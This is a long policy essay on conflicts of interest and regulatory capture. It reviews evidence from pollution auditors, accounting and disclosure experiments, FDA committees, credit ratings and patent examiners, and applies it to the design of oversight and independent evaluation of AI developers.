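Many biologists have long preferred that their profession police itself. They argue that people who understand an experiment can best judge its dangers, and that state control threatens free inquiry. People in Germany debated self-regulation directly when considering dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research that others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. One example of such research is work that made a bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals.

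Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, describes two rival plans from 2014. The German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, asked for a law that would define the research it covered and create a national commission that scientists would have to consult before starting. Several of its members went further and wanted to require approval from a federal authority. The German Research Foundation and the National Academy of Sciences, the two leading professional bodies, wanted research institutions to write their own ethics rules and set up their own committees. In 2016 they suggested that existing research ethics committees could take on the work.

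Those committees exist mainly to protect participants in medical studies. A typical one has at least six members, including a lawyer qualified as a judge, a medical ethicist and three clinicians. Salloch gives three reasons why they are a poor safeguard against bioterrorism. First, a profession's ethical code binds its own members, but the person who turns a published method into a weapon will usually be an outsider. Second, committee members know little about terrorism or biological warfare and had no established link to the security agencies, which might be unwilling to share secret intelligence with a university committee. Third, the scientists on the committee have an interest in letting research go ahead, because their profession rewards new results.

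Defenders of self-control can answer the second point by adding security experts to the committees. The conflict of interest is harder to resolve. A national commission would probably have to draw on many of the same scientists, although its members would be less likely to work at the applicant's institution. Salloch accepts that free inquiry matters but doubts that it can outweigh the risk of mass casualties. She notes that other scientists can often confirm a result even if its dangerous details are not published in full. She would keep committees to advise researchers who come forward with doubts, and regulate high-risk work by law.

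Her argument rests on what professions are and what their members know, because at the time there was only anecdotal evidence of how German committees handled suspect projects. By March 2018, some German institutions had set up new committees and others were using existing ones, but some had no plans for internal review.

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would set standards and discipline its members. Sharma hopes that a professional duty would outweigh an employer's instructions. An engineer who could lose her licence has a reason to refuse a dangerous order, but her employer still pays her salary, and colleagues who want jobs at the same few companies would judge her conduct.

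### An industry body under public supervision

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, writes and enforces rules for securities brokers. Brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and the industry pays for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can overrule it.

FINRA drafts new rules and submits them to the SEC, which has to approve them. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules on its own, though Thomas says it seldom edits them. FINRA's staff examine member firms and bring disciplinary cases. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

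Self-regulation by the exchanges under SEC oversight began as a compromise. When Congress was designing securities regulation in the 1930s, an assistant secretary of commerce argued that government could not effectively police the exchanges directly on such a scale. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* quotes him admitting that the exchanges "might not be as diligent as we would wish". At first, the SEC held its main powers over them in reserve. Congress gave it authority to initiate rules as well as approve them in 1975, and made membership of FINRA's predecessor compulsory for brokers in 1983. The model people now want to copy therefore acquired much of its public control decades after it started.

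*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) examines a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI version of FINRA. Thomas gives the fullest argument for such a body. He argues that an industry body could pay market salaries and write rules faster than an agency, and that the president could not dismiss its board. Because he expects companies to try to capture it, he proposes that independent governors outnumber those from industry by two or three, and that developers elect the industry governors together so that no firm owns a seat. The supervisor could also impose its own rule if the body failed to write an adequate one by a deadline. In an earlier article, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, he argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal public process would be an improvement.

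Some of these defences are weaker than others. Thomas would require each new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. He wants people whom the industry respects, but this also lets the industry veto its own overseers. He expects companies to favour strict enforcement because each wants its rivals scrutinised. That should work where a rule burdens one firm more than the rest. But if a rule would delay every developer by a year, they all gain if it is never written, and only the independent governors and the supervisor are left to oppose them.

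Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws on the record of finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) to argue that such bodies can play a small part in AI regulation but cannot replace public rules. He fears a system that would entrench a few incumbents and their investors to the public's detriment. Thomas also wants a public supervisor, so the two differ mainly over who writes the rules. Under Thomas's plan, the industry body would normally write the first draft, and the supervisor would step in if it proved inadequate. The supervisor would therefore start from the industry's view of a risk and, if short of experts, may find it hard to think of rules the industry didn't propose.

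Conservative and libertarian critics object that FINRA exercises government power without being part of the government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls that a year earlier the outlet published a call to abolish such bodies as opaque and unaccountable, but it now argues that frontier AI moves too fast for conventional rule-making. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) calls FINRA a "so-called" self-regulating organisation and points out that it has the equivalent of administrative law judges, the officials who hear cases inside federal agencies. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that American courts tolerate private regulators only when they remain subordinate to public officials, so a body with real power over unwilling companies needs close supervision. But closer supervision makes the body more like the agency its supporters wanted to avoid.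 Cato also opposes letting one private organisation write the standards, inspect the laboratories and suspend releases.

The history of finance does not clearly favour either side. *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* (2012) recounts that neither the SEC nor FINRA uncovered Bernard Madoff's fraud, which newspapers put at 50 billion dollars when it collapsed. This failure counts equally against FINRA and the public agency above it, and it shows that two overseers can miss the same fraud.

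### Licensed regulators that compete for clients

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market much like the one that Bova and colleagues modelled, in which government sets the required results and private regulators choose how to achieve them. For example, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. A private regulator would apply for a licence by showing that its methods keep accidents within that limit. Every car company would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could inspect and fine it, but the company could choose its regulator and switch to another. The government would audit the regulators and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients had too many accidents.

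They expect competition among private regulators to attract investment in better methods of regulation. A private regulator could collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before a crash. They contrast this with the main ISO standard for managing AI, which requires a company to adopt a policy and assess the impacts of its AI systems but lets it decide the technical details.

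Companies that can choose their regulator might pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency alone, because one that missed the government's target would lose its licence. That threat is believable only if companies have another regulator to move to. The government could hardly shut down a regulator that served most of the industry, so Hadfield and Clark suggest that it might have to limit each regulator's market share.

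Ball's version is voluntary. A certified developer is protected from lawsuits over users' misuse, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revokes a regulator's licence, every client loses that protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But a failure at one developer might force the government to expose several of the country's leading developers to lawsuits, so officials may prefer to give the regulator another chance.

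The scheme depends on measuring results, which is much easier for car crashes than for catastrophes. Suppose the clients of a strict regulator have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a lax one have a one in 1,000 chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99.9% chance of a clean record and the lax one has 99%. The government could barely tell them apart by their records. It would have to judge their methods instead, or stage its own attacks on their clients' systems, as Hadfield and Clark suggest for drones. Either way, it would need its own technical staff, as Bova and colleagues accept for their market.

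### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed keeping the close relationship between regulators and companies but letting a third party watch it. This proposal could accompany any of these forms. They thought regulators and companies often achieve more by cooperating than by fighting in court, but the closeness that makes cooperation possible also makes capture easier. Rotating the inspectors or removing their discretion would reduce capture but also damage cooperation.

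Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. In a unionised factory, elected safety representatives could fill this role. A regulator who wanted to be lenient with a company would then have to persuade the group to agree, or expect it to sue the company. Companies might try to win over the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to replace one that has become too close to a company.

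Full information is a problem when the information is dangerous. Details of how to make a virus more transmissible, or how to get past an AI model's safeguards, become riskier as more people read them. A representative with a security clearance could read them but could not tell the group's members what she had seen, so they would have to trust her much as the public has to trust the regulator. Money is another problem. Hadfield and Clark note that large companies can assign full-time staff to standard-setting, while non-profit groups usually can't, and a group that can't prepare for meetings gains little from a seat. Erickson alleges that some of the donors behind AI safety groups also invest in Anthropic. If he is right, replacing one such group with another would help only if the second had different backers.

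### Facts that would settle some of the disagreement

Several of these disputes depend on whether an overseer goes easy on whoever pays it, which may differ between an industry levy and a client's fee. Thomas would fund his body through a charge on companies that provide computing power, which no single developer could withhold. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, a company unhappy with its regulator could switch to another and pay that one instead. If payment biases findings mainly when the payer can choose the examiner, the levy is fairly safe, and a regulatory market needs a third party to assign companies to regulators. If any industry money biases findings, both plans are vulnerable, and so are public agencies funded by fees from the firms they regulate.

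People also disagree about whether an overseer can be expert without being close to the industry. An article in INSEAD Knowledge argues that the knowledge gap between regulators and companies is even wider in AI than in finance. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, said in Washington that regulation needs "more industry voice" because markets are so complicated, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*. Ball, who expects private regulators to hire from AI companies, would make staff sell their shares, keep recent industry employees off the boards and limit the proportion of staff with an industry background. Those measures would do little about cultural capture, and researchers can test whether a shared outlook changes an overseer's findings.

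It is also unclear whether self-regulation works without state backing. The INSEAD article says that hardly any attempts in the technology industry have succeeded, but this is a judgement rather than a count. FINRA's record can't settle the question, because the SEC has always overseen FINRA and brokers cannot simply leave. A voluntary body of AI developers would have no such overseer, and a developer that disliked its rules could resign.

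## Experiments on auditors and on disclosure

An auditor paid by a company may report favorably on it because of the money, or because careful companies happen to hire that auditor. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by changing who pays and comparing the reports. The most informative experiments so far concern factory pollution, company accounts and jars of coins.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

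In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The court tried to limit the conflict of interest by barring audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and by allowing the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

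These safeguards did not work. An honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and some auditors would sell a report for as little as 10,000 (about 200 dollars). At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities.

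At 233 plants, picked at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered an honest audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, at the same place in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks.
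- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

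Where plants chose their auditors, the reports clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. This difference is evidence that auditors lied, because the colleges would have found the same cluster if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if a captured regulator had set the limit where most plants could just meet it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

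The new arrangement cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them. 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. This comparison uses the auditors' own readings. Duflo and colleagues also compared each firm's readings with the colleges', but could do so for far fewer readings. That difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

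Plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the control group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

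The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. More honest audits probably affected these plants most because the regulator was most likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

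### Why no single change gets the credit

Each treated plant got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. If plants still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would win business even with occasional back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an assigned auditor could take a bribe from the plant. Higher pay without checks would have raised dishonest auditors' income without making them more honest.

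The trial provides some weaker evidence on two of the parts. Auditors in the treatment group reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. Something else might have changed then, but the jump is large and interrupts a steady decline. Auditors of control plants also appear to have become more accurate shortly after a college checked one of their readings. The trial provides no comparable evidence on random assignment or the central pool.

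This gap matters for the choice between paying auditors through an industry levy and through a client's fee. In the Gujarat trial, plants stopped choosing their auditors and stopped paying them at the same time. Auditors were paid from a pool of money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the trial did not test a levy. It shows that auditors can become much more honest when plants neither choose nor pay them, but not whether ending the choice alone would have been enough.

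### Auditors who believe their own reports

A Gujarati auditor who reported a reading without taking it knew the number was false. But an accountant deciding whether a company has valued its assets fairly may have no clear right answer, and can favour a client without noticing. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had.

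Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in approvals is modest, but the auditors had no real client and no money at stake. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice.

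A second experiment tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to be accurate. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated the sale of an invented company. The agents then privately estimated the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

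The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by about 0.9 million, but they were 2.9 million above the experts. Buyers' agents said they had lowered theirs by about 0.1 million, but they were 4.2 million below the experts.

The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly between those paid a flat fee, those with a stake in the price, and those hoping for more work from the client. In a third experiment, agents who never met their client were somewhat less biased than those who spent a few minutes getting to know them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These two null results are weak evidence, because each experiment had only 56 agents spread over three conditions. A few minutes of contact is also a poor test of the cultural capture that can develop over years.

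The private valuations suggest that rewards may do little to change the judgment of an overseer who sincerely sees no flaw. The reward was only three dollars, and a larger one might have made the agents think harder. But the agents were also willing to bet on bad estimates. In the third experiment, 57% bet that they were within 1.5 million of the experts, and only 25% were. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the underlying process "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

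Paying auditors from a central pool may therefore not be enough if they still think of the company as their client. The experiment with professional auditors suggests that telling them they work for someone who wants the truth, such as an investor or a regulator, could help.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure. Disclosure costs little and lets the professional keep the conflict. It protects the people being advised only if they can guess how much the conflict has biased the advice and correct for it, and if disclosure does not make the advice worse.

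Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, 147 students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between 10 and 30 dollars. Estimators, who earned more for accurate guesses, saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. For half of the advisers rewarded for high guesses, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this conflict to the estimator.

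The six jars held 18.16 dollars on average.

| What earned the adviser more | Average suggestion | Excess over the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess, with no disclosure | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less, but they discounted it by less than $2.50 more than estimators who didn't know, while disclosure had raised the advice by $4. The estimators who knew also guessed less accurately and earned less, while their advisers earned more. In the last three rounds, the experimenters announced each jar's true value after the guesses, but this did not help.

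Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect estimators to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both explanations.

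Another experiment in Cain's dissertation helps explain why the estimators didn't correct enough. In it, 112 students saw figures for the population of the United States and other quantities, each 50% too high or 50% too low, and then gave their own estimates. Some students read that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up, and others that the person was trying to push it down. Their estimates still shifted strongly toward the suggested figures, and the warnings had no significant effect.

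Unlike anonymous students, real advisers often have a reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation to the coin-jar experiment. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that disclosure does less harm in some other laboratory experiments that include feedback, sanctions or professional norms. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, their main concern, a doctor with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe the advice, so the patient has no obvious lie to discount.

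Participants in the coin-jar experiment also had few ways to respond to a disclosure. Estimators could not ask for another adviser, and advisers could not refuse the pay that created the conflict. A regulator who learns that an evaluator holds shares in a developer can appoint a different evaluator or order a second test, without having to guess the size of the bias. An evaluator who knows that the conflict will become public may sell the shares first. Disclosure is more promising when it leads to steps like these than when it only warns the reader.

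### How far these results apply to AI evaluation

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed who chose or paid an AI evaluator and measured the effect on the findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgement. The closest studies address other questions. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) compared how 71 students tested generative AI with and without help from AI tools. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models played developers, funders and a regulator. They mainly tested whether to keep benchmark content secret, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

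*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a system for AI similar to the one in Gujarat. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, a separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluators, and part of the money would be set aside for retesting. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for this proposal, but AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in several important ways.

More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample each year, and more of them wanted the new work than the researchers could use. Qualified AI evaluators, by contrast, are scarce, and many share professional and social networks with the developers' staff. A lottery among a few such evaluators would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one but would not change how they think. The developer would also still control access to the model. Plants in Gujarat had some influence over their readings too,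 because they knew each audit date and could run their pollution controls or reduce the boiler's load that day. A developer could go further and give an assigned evaluator too little time or too limited a version of the model, unless the assignment rules also guarantee access.

The back-checks would be hardest to copy. The colleges measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large gap usually pointed to a false report. AI evaluators can disagree honestly because a model's behavior depends on how they test it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that even an automated auditor's results can depend on the background information it receives. If a thorough evaluator gets a model to complete a dangerous task in six out of ten attempts, and a back-checker with simpler methods succeeds in only two, paying evaluators to match the back-checker would penalize the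 thorough evaluator for doing better work.

It is also unclear who would do the checking. The engineering colleges were not themselves allowed to audit the plants in the sample, so they had no business there to protect. The people best able to repeat a difficult AI test are mostly other evaluators, who want work and access from the same developers. Using an AI model to grade the results would not solve this. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites research showing that AI judges can prefer the output of related models, so their agreement does not count as independent confirmation.

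A second team can still easily check some parts of an AI evaluation, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether the saved records produce the published score. These checks would catch the kind of fabrication that was common in Gujarat. *Key Institutional Considerations* also suggests borrowing a method from forensic laboratories by mixing unmarked test cases into an evaluator's ordinary work. If a test case were a model with a planted flaw, the checkers would know the right answer. The test would show whether evaluators can find that kind of flaw, but not whether they would find one that nobody had thought to plant.

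The accounting experiments more closely resemble the harder part of the job, deciding whether a worrying result makes a model too dangerous to release. They support keeping the roles of adviser and judge separate. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that organisations involved in training models not evaluate them. Good intentions may not be enough to prevent bias, since Moore and colleagues' agents, after arguing for one side, could not return to a neutral view when they had a reason to.

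The coin-jar results apply less directly to AI evaluators, because evaluators usually publish under their own names and some of their readers are experts. But even an expert would struggle to tell how much a developer's fee had softened a report. The AEF-1 standard for AI evaluations, described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. The experiments suggest that this disclosure will protect readers only if somebody acts on it.

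Researchers could, at little cost, repeat the experiment on professional auditors using people who evaluate AI models. They could give all the evaluators the same ambiguous test results, tell half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had, and compare how many in each group judged the model safe to release.

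## Statistical studies of conflicts of interest and the revolving door

Experiments on auditors and advisers mostly involve small sums and no risk to anyone's career. Records of real decisions cover people with much more at stake, but their conflicts of interest were not assigned at random. A good study of these records therefore needs a comparison that separates the effect of a conflict from the effect of whatever led the person to have it.

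### Votes on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. It doesn't have to follow their votes but generally does. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 with the financial interests they had reported. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

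She reports her results as odds ratios. The odds of a favourable vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and a ratio of 1 means members with a tie had the same odds as members without any. The ratio was 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor and 4.97 for those who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, it was 1.16, too close to 1 to rule out chance. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the same results as probabilities of a favourable vote: 52% for members overall, 63% for those tied only to the sponsor, and 84% for those on its advisory boards alone.

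Enthusiasm for the particular drug could explain this pattern. General sympathy for the drug industry is a less likely explanation, because members who work with several companies presumably share it. Companies choose their own advisers and have little reason to choose sceptics, so the board seats may have gone to people who already favoured the drug. The figures are also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published p-values puts the true ratio for board members between about 1.6 and 15, and the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance.

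Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, reached a different conclusion about the same committees. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than their finances did. After an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval went up. Perhaps the specialists whom companies most want to hire are also the best at spotting a drug's problems.

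*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties were associated with their votes. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties were more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Selection probably explains part of this association, since a company is more likely to pay the travel costs of a patient its drug helped than of one it harmed.

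The committees also include patient and consumer representatives, much as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups a seat beside the regulator. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. The committees often did not disclose these ties. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether representatives with such ties voted differently.

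Researchers now have fewer votes to study because fewer meetings are held. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask* reports that the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher said that the current administration had cancelled nearly all meetings and instead convened ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts on the administration's favourite topics.

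### Research that companies pay for

An overseer with no ties to industry may still rely on evidence that a company financed. Cochrane's systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

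| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Poor methods don't explain the difference, because industry studies did as well as the others on most standard checks and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received the treatment). The reviewers concluded that sponsorship causes a bias that the standard checks miss.

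The main rival explanation is that companies pay for expensive trials only when they expect them to succeed, which would produce more favourable results without any distortion. This explains the last row of the table less well, because a company that backs good products doesn't need conclusions that go beyond its results. But that row is based on only six papers, and its interval almost reaches 1.

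Reviews of artificially sweetened drinks allow a cleaner comparison because they all assess the same question and no sponsor can pick a better product to test. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews whose authors had conflicts of interest with the food industry, and in 4 of 9 reviews whose authors had none. Competitors of the sweetener industry funded all four unfavourable reviews by authors with conflicts. The conclusions therefore matched the funders' interests, although the sample was small (31 reviews) and funders could have sought out authors who already agreed with them.

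More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. The rate was not significantly different in trials that made their full protocol or statistical analysis plan available. Since these are the most cited trials, and successful treatments attract citations, the rates probably overstate how often ordinary trials favour their sponsors.

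### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings, but the agencies later began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

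In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the issuer's prospects should have moved both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, which were those whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit. A general relaxation of its standards should have affected the other bonds too.

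Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after rating agencies began charging issuers, their predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too harsh. Issuers may also be more willing to share information with an agency they pay.

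Returning to investor-paid ratings would not remove the conflict either. An investor who already owns a bond usually wants a high rating, while one about to buy it may prefer a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings moved with the paying client's position, though less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

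### Fees paid to a drug regulator

A bond issuer can threaten to take its business to another rating agency, but a drug company that wants to sell in the United States can only go to the FDA for approval. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies that apply for approval, mainly so that it could hire more reviewers and decide faster. These "user fees" provided $3.3 billion of the FDA's $6.9 billion budget in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years*.

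Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, counted how many new drugs approved before and after the 1992 law later received a black-box warning, the most prominent safety warning on an American drug label. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, and concluded that the evidence did not support critics who say faster reviews have made drugs less safe.

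This result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence. The FDA decides which drugs carry these warnings, so if the fees had made it lenient towards companies, it might also have become slower to issue warnings. The law also changed the number of reviewers and the speed of review along with the source of funding. More reviewers could have improved safety while shorter reviews reduced it, leaving no visible change overall.

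Fees can also give companies influence that doesn't show up in any single approval. The fee programme expires in September 2027, and the FDA negotiates its renewal with the industry. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that at a meeting in February 2026, industry representatives asked why spending on salaries from the fees had risen in a year when the agency cut staff. *Worst of Both Worlds* (Finley, 2026) argues that the fees expose the FDA to industry influence without protecting it from political interference. Testing that claim would require evidence that the negotiations had changed what the agency does, which counts of drug warnings can't provide.

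### Officials who leave for industry

A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent and how much it will cover. Many examiners leave the US patent office after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

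The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within narrow technical units, so examiners can't pick strong applications from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's decisions on applications from different firms. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firm that later hired them than for other firms. The average grant rate across all applications was 63%. The 8.5-point estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for how lenient the examiner is in general and how often the firm's applications succeed in general.

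Patent examiners don't know in advance which firm will offer them a job, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for leniency towards other likely employers. They assumed that an examiner who took a job in one place would also have considered nearby firms. In the strictest comparison, examiners' grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer.

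The obvious rival explanation is that an examiner who happens to see good applications from a firm approves them and then decides to work there. Several results count against it:

- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents. Better applications should have received more.
- Leniency towards a future employer averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth, but 7.4 points in weak years, when fewer firms were hiring.
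- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near the places where they had studied, and these were also the places where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

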